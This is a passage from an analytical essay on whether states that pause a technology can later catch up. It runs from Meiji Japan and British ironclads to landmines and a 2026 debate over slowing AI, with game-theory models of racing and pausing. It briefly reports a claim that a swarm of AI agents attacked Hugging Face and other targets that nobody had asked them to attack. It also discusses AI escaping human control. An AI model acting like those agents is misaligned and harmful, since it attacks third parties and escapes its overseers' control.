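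| Technical books in Japanese in the national library | 706 (1880) | 2,823 (1890) |
| Boys in elementary school | 40% (1874) | 91% (1890) |
| Girls in elementary school | 15% (1874) | 72% (1890) |
| Manufactured goods as a share of exports | About 25% (1868–83) | About 60% (from 1896) |
| Yearly growth in income per person | 0.6% (1870–85) | 1.4% (1885–1900) |

Industry hardly grew for fifteen years after the new government took over, although the government had carried out most of its famous reforms by 1875. Juhász and colleagues think entrepreneurs were held back by a lack of technical books they could read. To test this, they measured how closely the wording for each industry in 460 English technical manuals matched summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. A close match suggests that the industrial revolution had produced a lot of useful knowledge for that industry. Textile yarn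 scored highest and lead lowest. If books mattered, the high-scoring industries should have grown fastest, but only in countries where people could read about the technology in their own language.

The results fit this prediction. In Japan, exports from an industry that scored one standard deviation higher grew 12 percentage points faster per year between the early 1880s and the late 1900s. Countries that spoke one of the four main technical languages showed a similar but weaker pattern, and other poor countries did not show it. In Japan, the pattern appeared only after 1890, when the translations were available.

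This is good evidence that Japan could use British technology when other poor countries couldn't, but weaker evidence that books were the reason, because the first large generation of schoolchildren and the first Japanese engineers reached the factories at about the same time. Seven of the ten highest-scoring industries made textiles, clothing or the machinery for them, so the result may also partly reflect a boom in that sector. Juhász and colleagues say only that access to technical knowledge may have been necessary but was not sufficient.

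Japan won wars before its industry had caught up. It beat China in 1895 and took Taiwan, and in 1905 it destroyed most of a Russian fleet at Tsushima. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, a study of how states copy weapons, Gilli and Gilli (2019) note that most Japanese warships in 1905 came from British yards. The navy bought foreign models, tested them thoroughly and improved on them. The last large warship Japan ordered abroad arrived from Britain in 1913, and Japanese yards built its three sister ships. Japan took about forty years to buy and train a navy that could beat a neighbour, and about sixty to build first-rate ships of its own.

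### What Japan started with and what it lost

Japan's recovery began from a fairly strong position. Many boys were in school before the government made attendance compulsory in 1872, and the country had skilled metalworkers and experienced officials. News of the Qing defeat in 1842 had alarmed some of those officials well before the Americans came. In 1850 the Saga domain used a Dutch book to build a furnace for casting iron cannon.

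Few Japanese knew much about Western technology. Juhász and colleagues found only 23 Dutch technical books from before 1870 in Japanese libraries, even though Dutch was the one European language Japanese scholars had long been able to study. When the lord of Satsuma wanted a cotton mill, his adviser Ishikawa Masatatsu could not read the English book about it, so he sent it to Nagasaki for translation into Dutch, which took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired Ishikawa. Japan's capacity to catch up lay mostly in its literate people and working administration, which the Tokugawa limits on guns and foreign trade had left intact.

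Japan was also lucky that the Western powers mainly wanted trade and were busy in the 1850s and 1860s with the Crimean War, a rebellion in India and the American Civil War. A neighbour set on conquest, as Selim was in Egypt, would not have given the Japanese forty years to catch up.

Japan caught up early enough to keep its independence, but the delay still did lasting harm. The shogunate lost power, and a rebellion by former warriors in 1877 killed more than 10,000 people. Foreign consuls kept their courts in Japan until 1899, and Japan did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911. After a long relative decline, Japanese income per person in 1913 was less than a third of Britain's, according to Angus Maddison's estimates.

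### The Royal Navy lets France go first

A state can recover much faster if it holds back a technology but keeps the factories and skills to build it. The Royal Navy did this for part of the nineteenth century. It had the world's largest wooden fleet, so an invention that made wooden ships obsolete would have wiped out its advantage.

Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for designing the navy's ships, explained the policy in a statement quoted in *The Great Race* (Breemer, 2011). He had often argued that it was not in Britain's interest to adopt changes that would require a new class of costly ships until foreign powers forced it to. Once a rival built such ships, he said, Britain had to do the same "without a moment's delay". According to an article in Scientific American (1987), the navy's leaders, the Admiralty, watched their rivals closely and then made the minimum response.

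In 1858 France began building the *Gloire*, a steam frigate with iron armour over a wooden hull. This forced Britain to respond, and it ordered the *Warrior* in May 1859. France launched the *Gloire* in November 1859, and Britain launched the *Warrior* thirteen months later, in December 1860. The *Warrior* was nearly twice as big and more heavily armed, with a hull made entirely of iron.

Britain could respond this fast because the Admiralty's caution had never applied to private shipbuilders. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel had launched the *Great Britain*, a large iron passenger ship with a screw propeller, in 1843. Britain also made more than four times as much pig iron as France. British yards and ironworks gained experience with the new materials while the navy kept ordering wooden battleships.

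Historians disagree about how cautious the navy was. The naval historian Andrew Lambert, in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, argues that Britain deliberately let the French go first because it knew it could outbuild them. By March 1858 it had a design for an ironclad but did not want to start an arms race. Breemer describes the Admiralty testing the screw propeller in the 1840s, including a tug-of-war between a screw steamer and a paddle steamer. The navy was therefore slow to build new kinds of ship in numbers, but it kept studying them.

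Others at the time thought Britain had responded too weakly. Howard Fuller, in *Seagoing purposes indispensable to the defence of this country*, points out that the *Warrior*'s bow and stern had no armour and its steering gear was exposed. Lord Palmerston, by then prime minister again, called it "a fine yacht, but not an efficient Ship of War". Early in 1861 the Admiralty's naval members warned that France might command the Channel by the spring of 1862.

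That did not happen, partly because France built slowly. It ordered ten more ironclads in 1860 but finished them only between 1865 and 1867. Lambert adds that Napoleon III wanted the fleet mainly to pressure Britain into supporting his plans for Europe, and that he gave up the race once Britain showed it would pay to compete. A richer or more aggressive rival might have made better use of its head start.

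The policy also depended on good information, because a state that plans to wait for its rivals has to be able to see what they are building. A warship on a slipway is very hard to hide, and in 1858 a British officer saw the *Gloire* under construction at Toulon and sent home a report on its timbers, guns and engine. The United States had no such warning about the Soviet biological weapons programme and learned its scale only after nearly two decades.

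### Skills that disappear

Keeping a technology in reserve is harder when the necessary skills exist mainly in people's heads. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that this is true even of the atomic bomb. They write that if designers stop working and train no successors, nuclear weapons will have been uninvented in an important though qualified sense. A government that wanted them back would have to reinvent part of the work.

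Their evidence comes from the history of weapons programmes and from designers' recollections. In a short version for The Independent, they describe how the physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the bomb to be easy to build once they had enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too simple. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

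The United States never stopped maintaining nuclear weapons, but it later had trouble remaking one of the materials in them. In the 2000s it needed more of a classified warhead material, code-named Fogbank, that it had last made in 1989. Most of the people who had made it had left, and their records were incomplete. The first new batches failed. Engineers eventually found that their modern methods removed an impurity that the old process had depended on without anyone realising it. Production did not resume until 2008.

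A state that gives up nuclear weapons can build them again even after it has lost the skills. Several countries built their first bomb with no experience, and a state that starts again knows that the weapon works and has better computers than the pioneers did. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as a goal for disarmament because it slows any return to nuclear weapons. A state that disarms alone faces this delay while its rivals do not.

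### Why modern weapons are harder to copy

A state without its own experience of a weapon can try to copy a rival's. Imperial Germany did this well. Britain's *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete, entered service in December 1906, and Germany's first equivalent followed in less than three years.

Gilli and Gilli argue that such quick copying is now much less likely because weapons have become more complicated. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Every added part can interfere with others, and a gap a tenth of a millimetre too wide can ruin a jet engine.

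Stolen plans are of limited help to a state trying to catch up. Asked about Chinese hacking in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), an interview in The Diplomat, Mauro Gilli answered that plans may be out of date or leave out how to produce a material or fit the parts together. He said China had worked on advanced jet engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in the previous decade, yet its best engines still exploded in ground tests. He thinks political will cannot replace years of practice, though political scientists often object that a government can succeed if it wants a weapon badly enough.

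By 2025 China had well over 200 J-20 stealth fighters, more than the United States has F-22s, the American fighter the J-20 is supposed to rival. Most of the newer J-20s use Chinese engines. The J-20 entered service about eleven years after the F-22, and analysts still disagree about whether it is as good. The delay fits Gilli and Gilli's argument, but the outcome suggests that a determined great power can close even this kind of gap.

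The argument also fits some weapons better than others. In 2024 Ukraine made well over a million drones, many from cheap commercial parts, although Mauro Gilli had remarked in the 2019 interview that the debate about drone warfare had almost completely faded away. A state that has fallen behind in fighter aircraft may not need to copy its rival's if it can build enough missiles and drones to threaten them. It would have much more trouble if it needed the complex aircraft themselves.

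### Does progress jump when a pause ends?

An abstaining state might hope to catch up in one jump after lifting its ban, because engines, materials and computers would have kept improving during the ban and it could use all those improvements at once. Some people who study AI expect such a jump after a pause in AI development and consider it dangerous.

One researcher looked for earlier cases in which a steady trend stopped for outside reasons and then made up the lost ground. He went through several hundred graphs, drawn from a database of 135 technologies and from 21 detailed case studies, and found only one real match, the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted engineers and factories to other work, and made little progress until 1963. By then drivers could buy jet engines, which had first gone to military aircraft. The record then rose sharply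 for two years but did not quite return to the old trend.

The end of American alcohol prohibition in 1933 might have been another example, since industry in general had improved a lot in those thirteen years. But he found no usable figures on production costs, and people drank less after the ban than before it.

The lack of jumps has several plausible explanations. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. After scientists paused some genetic experiments in 1974, for example, they resumed most of them under strict new guidelines. Investors and students also move to other fields and may not return when the ban ends. If the restricted industry was a major buyer of some component, that component will improve more slowly too.

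These graphs mostly show the best performance or lowest cost anywhere in the world, so they are more relevant to a worldwide pause than to one state abstaining alone. When one state abstains, its rivals keep making progress, and the state can later buy their products, hire their experts and read their books, as Japan did. Such a state has little reason, based on the search, to expect a sudden leap, but the search does not show that it will stay behind.

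### The return of the landmine

A government can also lift a ban before it suffers a defeat. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on or near them. Russia never joined, so its neighbours that did join gave up a weapon their most likely enemy kept. Finland joined in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015.

Six NATO members that border Russia belonged to the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, and in 2025 all except Norway decided to leave. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving on 18 March, and Finland announced its plan two weeks later.

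| State | Formal notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The governments all cited the worsening threat from Russia. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), attributes Finland's change of mind above all to what it learned about Russian strategy and tactics from the war in Ukraine. Political changes in Finland and the United States also mattered, as did Finland's population and finances. Finland's border with Russia is more than 1,300 kilometres long, and mines let fewer soldiers hold more ground.

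Leaving the treaty was quicker than rearming. Newdick's *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (2026) reports that Finland is restarting production at home and plans to make a million mines. Finland had destroyed about that many. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the expected date for full operational capability, about two years and nine months after Finland announced its decision to leave. Mines are among the simplest weapons a modern army uses, so a state that had given up something more complex would need much longer.

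The Ottawa Treaty's rules make it risky for a state to delay withdrawing. A state must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty while it fights Russia, but according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this.

Lifting the ban also has drawbacks. Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, warns of civilian casualties and weaker humanitarian law. Global Rift cites a count of at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, the most since 2020. Sweden remains in the treaty and interprets it strictly, so its troops cannot plan or carry out operations that use Finnish mines, even though the two countries are now allies.

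No war has tested whether the five states changed their minds early enough. They have had time to rearm partly because so much of the Russian army is fighting in Ukraine.

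## Does the pattern hold for artificial intelligence?

Finland expects to replace the mines it destroyed in less than three years, but many opponents of slowing AI down think a state that fell behind in AI could never recover, because the technology helps to improve itself. If they are right, the fourth step of the belief would hold for AI, even though Japan and the Royal Navy both caught up in other technologies.

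### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons. First, AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer and might outrun people's ability to control it. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and he wanted democracies to limit the pace of progress and seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

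*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei also thinks democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over China. He agrees with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It proposes a law with speed limits on self-improving AI, along with talks with China and continued export controls.

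Amodei therefore accepts much of the belief that restraint is dangerous, and he differs from his opponents mainly over how much of the lead to give up. Bessent said in September that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium but not all safeguards. He wanted the heads of the AI companies to meet members of Congress and work out "the right balance", as *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026) reports. President Trump called the dire warnings exaggerated, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

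Chris Brose of Anduril made the strongest claim, saying in Thiessen's column that a country's lead in AI can be "never recoverable" once lost.

### China's position

Beijing rejected Amodei's call too. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", partly because China strongly opposes any American attempt to contain its economy. They think Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

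Chinese leaders also seem to want different things from AI than Americans do. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) questioned a dozen specialists. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries, whereas Americans judge every development by whether it brings human-level AI closer. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thinks Chinese companies take human-level and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. He thinks they see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on safety. A company with that plan has little reason to slow down while the Americans are still solving the hard problems.

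After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control". Neither side has promised to slow down, so an American slowdown now would still be unilateral restraint.

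A promise would also need to be verified, and Leicht and Singer warn that the science of verification is still young. Nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking for tools that would let the world pace AI development. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, Hal Brands similarly argues that Washington has to get serious about securing Chinese restraint in return.

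### Does a national ban bind?

Italy provides the best early evidence on whether a ban keeps AI out of use. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the ban's effect on programmers using the daily output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in Italy and other European countries. They compared the change in Italy after the ban with the change elsewhere to exclude anything that affected all European programmers. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians turned to tools for getting round the block, according to data on Google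 searches and on the Tor network, which hides a user's location.

Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users and found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The early loss of half the output is therefore a poor guide to what a country would lose by going without AI. ChatGPT was also only four months old when Italy banned it, and programmers now rely on AI far more.

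Investors took the ban more seriously. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI had stock returns about 9 per cent lower than less exposed companies did. Losing a chatbot for four weeks could hardly have done that much damage, so shareholders may have feared that Italy would restrict AI for years. Other news that affected technology companies in those weeks could also explain part of the difference.

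A government that wants to stop people using AI faces the problem the Ming court had with smugglers, because anyone can reach a foreign service through a private network, and many Chinese models are free to download. But Amodei and his allies want to restrain the training of new models, which is easier to police because only a few companies do it and it takes enormous data centres. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. So a government can make a leading company withdraw a product quickly, but it would need inspectors to know what the company was training.

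### How far ahead is the United States?

Chinese models lag American ones by "several months or more", according to Brookings, a think tank in Washington. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that they had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The AI Futures Project, whose figures Gan uses, puts the lead at four to eight months. Outsiders can compare only released models, and the leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the true lead could be longer.

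Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that computing power matters more than these few months, and estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast. These figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, because researchers cannot split every problem into parts and work on them all at once.

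Computing power is also useful outside research. Suppose China has 1 unit, the United States has 9, and China spends half a unit on research. An American company could match that research with half a unit, which would leave 8.5 American units for running AI in offices, factories and the armed forces, 17 times as much as China would have left. If three American companies each matched China's research, the ratio would still be 15. In Parrack's proposal, the United States would slow research but keep deploying AI, so it would give up much less than the Qing did when they refused railways.

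It is less certain how much a rival gains when the leader slows down, because followers learn from the leader. One method is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one. In September 2026 several US agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had extracted large amounts of output from American models, according to 中财网's *美财长警告中国AI领先将令美国一切无意义* (2026). *America First* suggests that if followers depend on public American models, the United States could slow down alone and keep its lead. It acknowledges that this is speculation and favors measuring how much of each foreign release depends on American work.

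Recent history shows that followers can catch up quickly, but the reason is unclear. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests of mathematics and coding. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, but DeepSeek's engineers had also developed and published efficient methods of their own. A leader that stops will slow its followers down if they mostly copy, but they will carry on at nearly the same speed if they mostly do their own research.

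The United States could also lose its lead without slowing down. Parrack warns that a rival who stole a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, could erase much or all of that lead overnight. A company developing AI as fast as it can has less time to improve its security, so some restraint might protect the lead.

### Does a lead do harm?

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts more harm than he demonstrates. Even with a better model, a country still has to mine the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the drones to the war. The United States could have the best model while China uses AI in more factories and vehicles. Bauschard thinks a lead becomes dangerous only when it gives one side a specific ability the other can't counter, such as launching cyberattacks that American systems can neither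 detect nor recover from.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the most developed argument that being first matters less than people think. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* examines how technologies with many uses, such as electricity, affected the balance of power. He argues that the states that gained most were those that spread such a technology through their whole economy, whether or not they had invented it.

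Ding applies this to AI in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, which answers an Anthropic paper claiming that a regime with a new military capability could field it in weeks. Electricity took decades to spread through armed forces, and it changed communications, transport and logistics more than it changed weapons. China has strong cloud computing companies, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. Ding calls this kind of weakness a "diffusion deficit" and expects it to slow China's use of AI too.

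One objection is that AI may help to spread itself. An AI agent can write the software that an office needs to use it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Ding replies by citing an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and their work shifted to designing conditions in which the agents could work well. If a small team at a leading AI company needed such changes, an army will need many more. But one of Ding's readers complained that he hardly considers the possibility that AI could improve itself very quickly. The criticism is fair, because his evidence comes from technologies that improved over decades.

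His argument seems convincing for factories, hospitals and tank divisions, but weaker for cyberattacks, because software can reach its targets without new factories or supply lines. If a technology's spread matters most, a state would lose little by delaying the next model but a lot by keeping current ones out of its offices and workshops.

Even a large lead in AI would not make it easy to conquer a nuclear-armed state. Some strategists think advanced AI could give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to impose its will on every rival indefinitely. Sheehan told Thompson that specialists in nuclear security find this hard to believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains that an attacker would have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a tolerable level. To do that, it would have to find or block nearly every surviving warhead, and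 an attacker that had never tried this could not be sure it would work. A state with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally lacks this protection.

A commanding lead may be dangerous for the leader too. Patell and Guest argue that if a rival thinks the United States is about to gain the power to destroy it, the rival may attack first, even if that power is technically impossible. States that came close to having a nuclear weapon faced a similar danger. This risk is a reason not to race, but a slowdown would reduce it only if the rival could see it.

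### Could a state that stopped catch up?

To illustrate how long a lead might last, suppose the follower is now where the leader was 8 months ago, and both sides advance steadily.

| What the leader does | Follower's speed, compared with the leader's former speed | Months until the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Equal | 8 |
| Stops | Half | 16 |
| Slows to half speed | Equal | 16 |
| Slows to half speed | Half | Never |

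Gan's economic model is more realistic because it divides the follower's progress into its own research and copying. Copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows down as the gap shrinks. With an 8-month lead and 58 per cent of the follower's progress coming from copying, the follower takes 12 months to catch up after the leader stops, halfway between the first two rows of the table. In Gan's main example, the lead is 6 months, but the follower still takes 12 months to catch up because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from copying.

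Brose is concerned with what happens after the follower overtakes the leader. The same equations can describe this if the two states swap places. Suppose the new leader advances by 2 units a month, the other state advances by 1 through its own research, and copying closes a tenth of the gap each month. The gap grows until it reaches 10 units, when copying adds 1 unit a month and both states advance at the same rate. The new leader covers 10 units in 5 months, so the other state stays 5 months behind. If the new leader could stop all copying, the gap would keep growing, as Brose fears. His claim therefore depends on secrecy as well as self-improvement.

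Self-improvement can still make a short delay leave a state far behind. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half only 3. A state 3 months behind near the end would therefore be missing half of the total progress. No earlier technology in this history improved so fast, and a state could not catch up by buying and training for forty years, as Japan did.

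But in the same scenario, a leader that stops for 36 months while the follower carries on can recover. The follower overtakes it, but the leader restarts and still reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6. Its data centres have kept growing during the pause, and at the same level of AI its research is more than seven times as fast as the follower's. The Royal Navy could let France build the first ironclad for a similar reason. The scenario's result depends on untested assumptions, and a follower that was ahead for many months might do a lot of damage before the leader returned. Still, it shows that a state that keeps its chips, power stations and engineers has more latent capacity than one that lets them go.

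The evidence for fast copying comes from released models. The self-improvement that worries Brose would happen inside companies that could keep their best systems secret, so past copying is only moderately reassuring. A government that wanted to slow down would be safer doing so while it was ahead and able to restart.

### When does stopping pay?

In 2026, researchers published two formal models of when a state would be better off stopping. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) present the first in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and argue that a ban on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, can be in a state's own interest. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban.

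Two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and one whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing this catastrophe, while a state that pauses and still wins has none. Racing makes a state more likely to win. With s for the safety of racing (0.85) and σ for uncertainty about the technology, a leader should pause even against a racing follower if:

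C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

Here L is the leader's chance of losing if both states race, and B is the benefit of racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ. The table gives the smallest C at which each state would pause in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), calculated from the model's formulas.

| | Evenly matched states | Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Follower with a 12% chance |
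|---|---|---|---|
| If the rival pauses | 1.6 | Always pauses | 3.6 |
| If the rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

If the gap between losing and catastrophe is 2.5 times the gap between winning and losing (C = 2.5), the leader pauses even though the follower races. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 per cent, but it also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 6 per cent. If C is 5, the follower pauses too. Two evenly matched states with a C of 5 will both pause if they trust each other and will otherwise both race.

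This contradicts the idea that racing is always the rational choice. But the model favors pausing by assuming that a state that pauses can still win and then faces no risk. Each state also chooses only once, so the model can't represent a leading state that pauses for six months and then looks at what its rival has done. The result depends most on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be (C). Roussel and colleagues point to open letters, polls and new safety institutes as signs that concern is rising. However, a president who considers the warnings exaggerated will act as if C were low, regardless of the polls.

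Gan's model treats stopping as an agreement that each side might secretly break. Each government either pauses or advances, with these payoffs in the main example:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | Both get 2.5 | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | Both get 1.0 |

Without inspections, each government does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get by cooperating. Inspections can change this because a government that caught its rival cheating in time would restart its own programme, leaving the cheat with only 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 per cent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Neither government will accept inspections whose burden exceeds the 1.5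 it gains from cooperating.

Gan's main finding is that such an agreement weakens over time. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the later a follower cheats, the faster it catches up. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years in. Inspectors then have to work faster, which costs more. In the example, both governments are willing to pay until month 18.9. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement. If both countries also do the same verified safety research, the agreement can last until month 25.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, and no agreement with it would work at the original inspection cost.

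These dates show which factors matter, especially cheap inspections and a large gap in computing power, but they are not forecasts, because the payoffs are invented.

In Gan's example, a state that stops alone gets 0.6 instead of 1.0, so it should race. The two models seem to disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about the state that pauses. Roussel and colleagues let it win anyway, while Gan gives it no share of control. Gan's conclusion also depends on valuing survival at 1 and control at 4. If survival were worth more than 3, waiting would beat racing even against a rival that had already cheated. But a rival that worked this out would know the other side was not going to restart, so no amount of inspection would deter it from cheating.

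### A danger to the builder

The historical cases have no close parallel to the risk that Roussel and colleagues call C. Guns, railways and battleships could harm the states that built them, but a state that won a race for them could expect to benefit. Even the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk did not threaten the Soviet Union itself.

The nearest precedent dates from 1942, early in the atomic bomb project, when Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and other physicists calculated that it would not, and the work continued. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for AI. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. These estimates are opinions about something that has never happened, and they could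 be far too high or too low.

If the risk is real, the case for racing is weaker, because a state could win the race and still be ruined by its own technology. People who believe that restraint dooms a state assume that winning would be safe, which may not be true. Losing a lead to a rival would still be bad, but a state could recover from relative decline.

The same risk limits what a state can achieve by abstaining alone. When the United States gave up its germ weapons, it no longer risked an accident in its own laboratories, and a Soviet accident was unlikely to reach it. A rival's AI that escaped control could harm every country, including those that had stopped. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months, the chance falls to 29 per cent, almost as much as with a joint pause of the same length, but only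 if the first country to finish can make the other's AI safe as well. A monthly ceiling on risk that applies only to the leader is worse than a race. It raises the chance to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader late in the process and lets a less careful follower catch up when AI is most dangerous.
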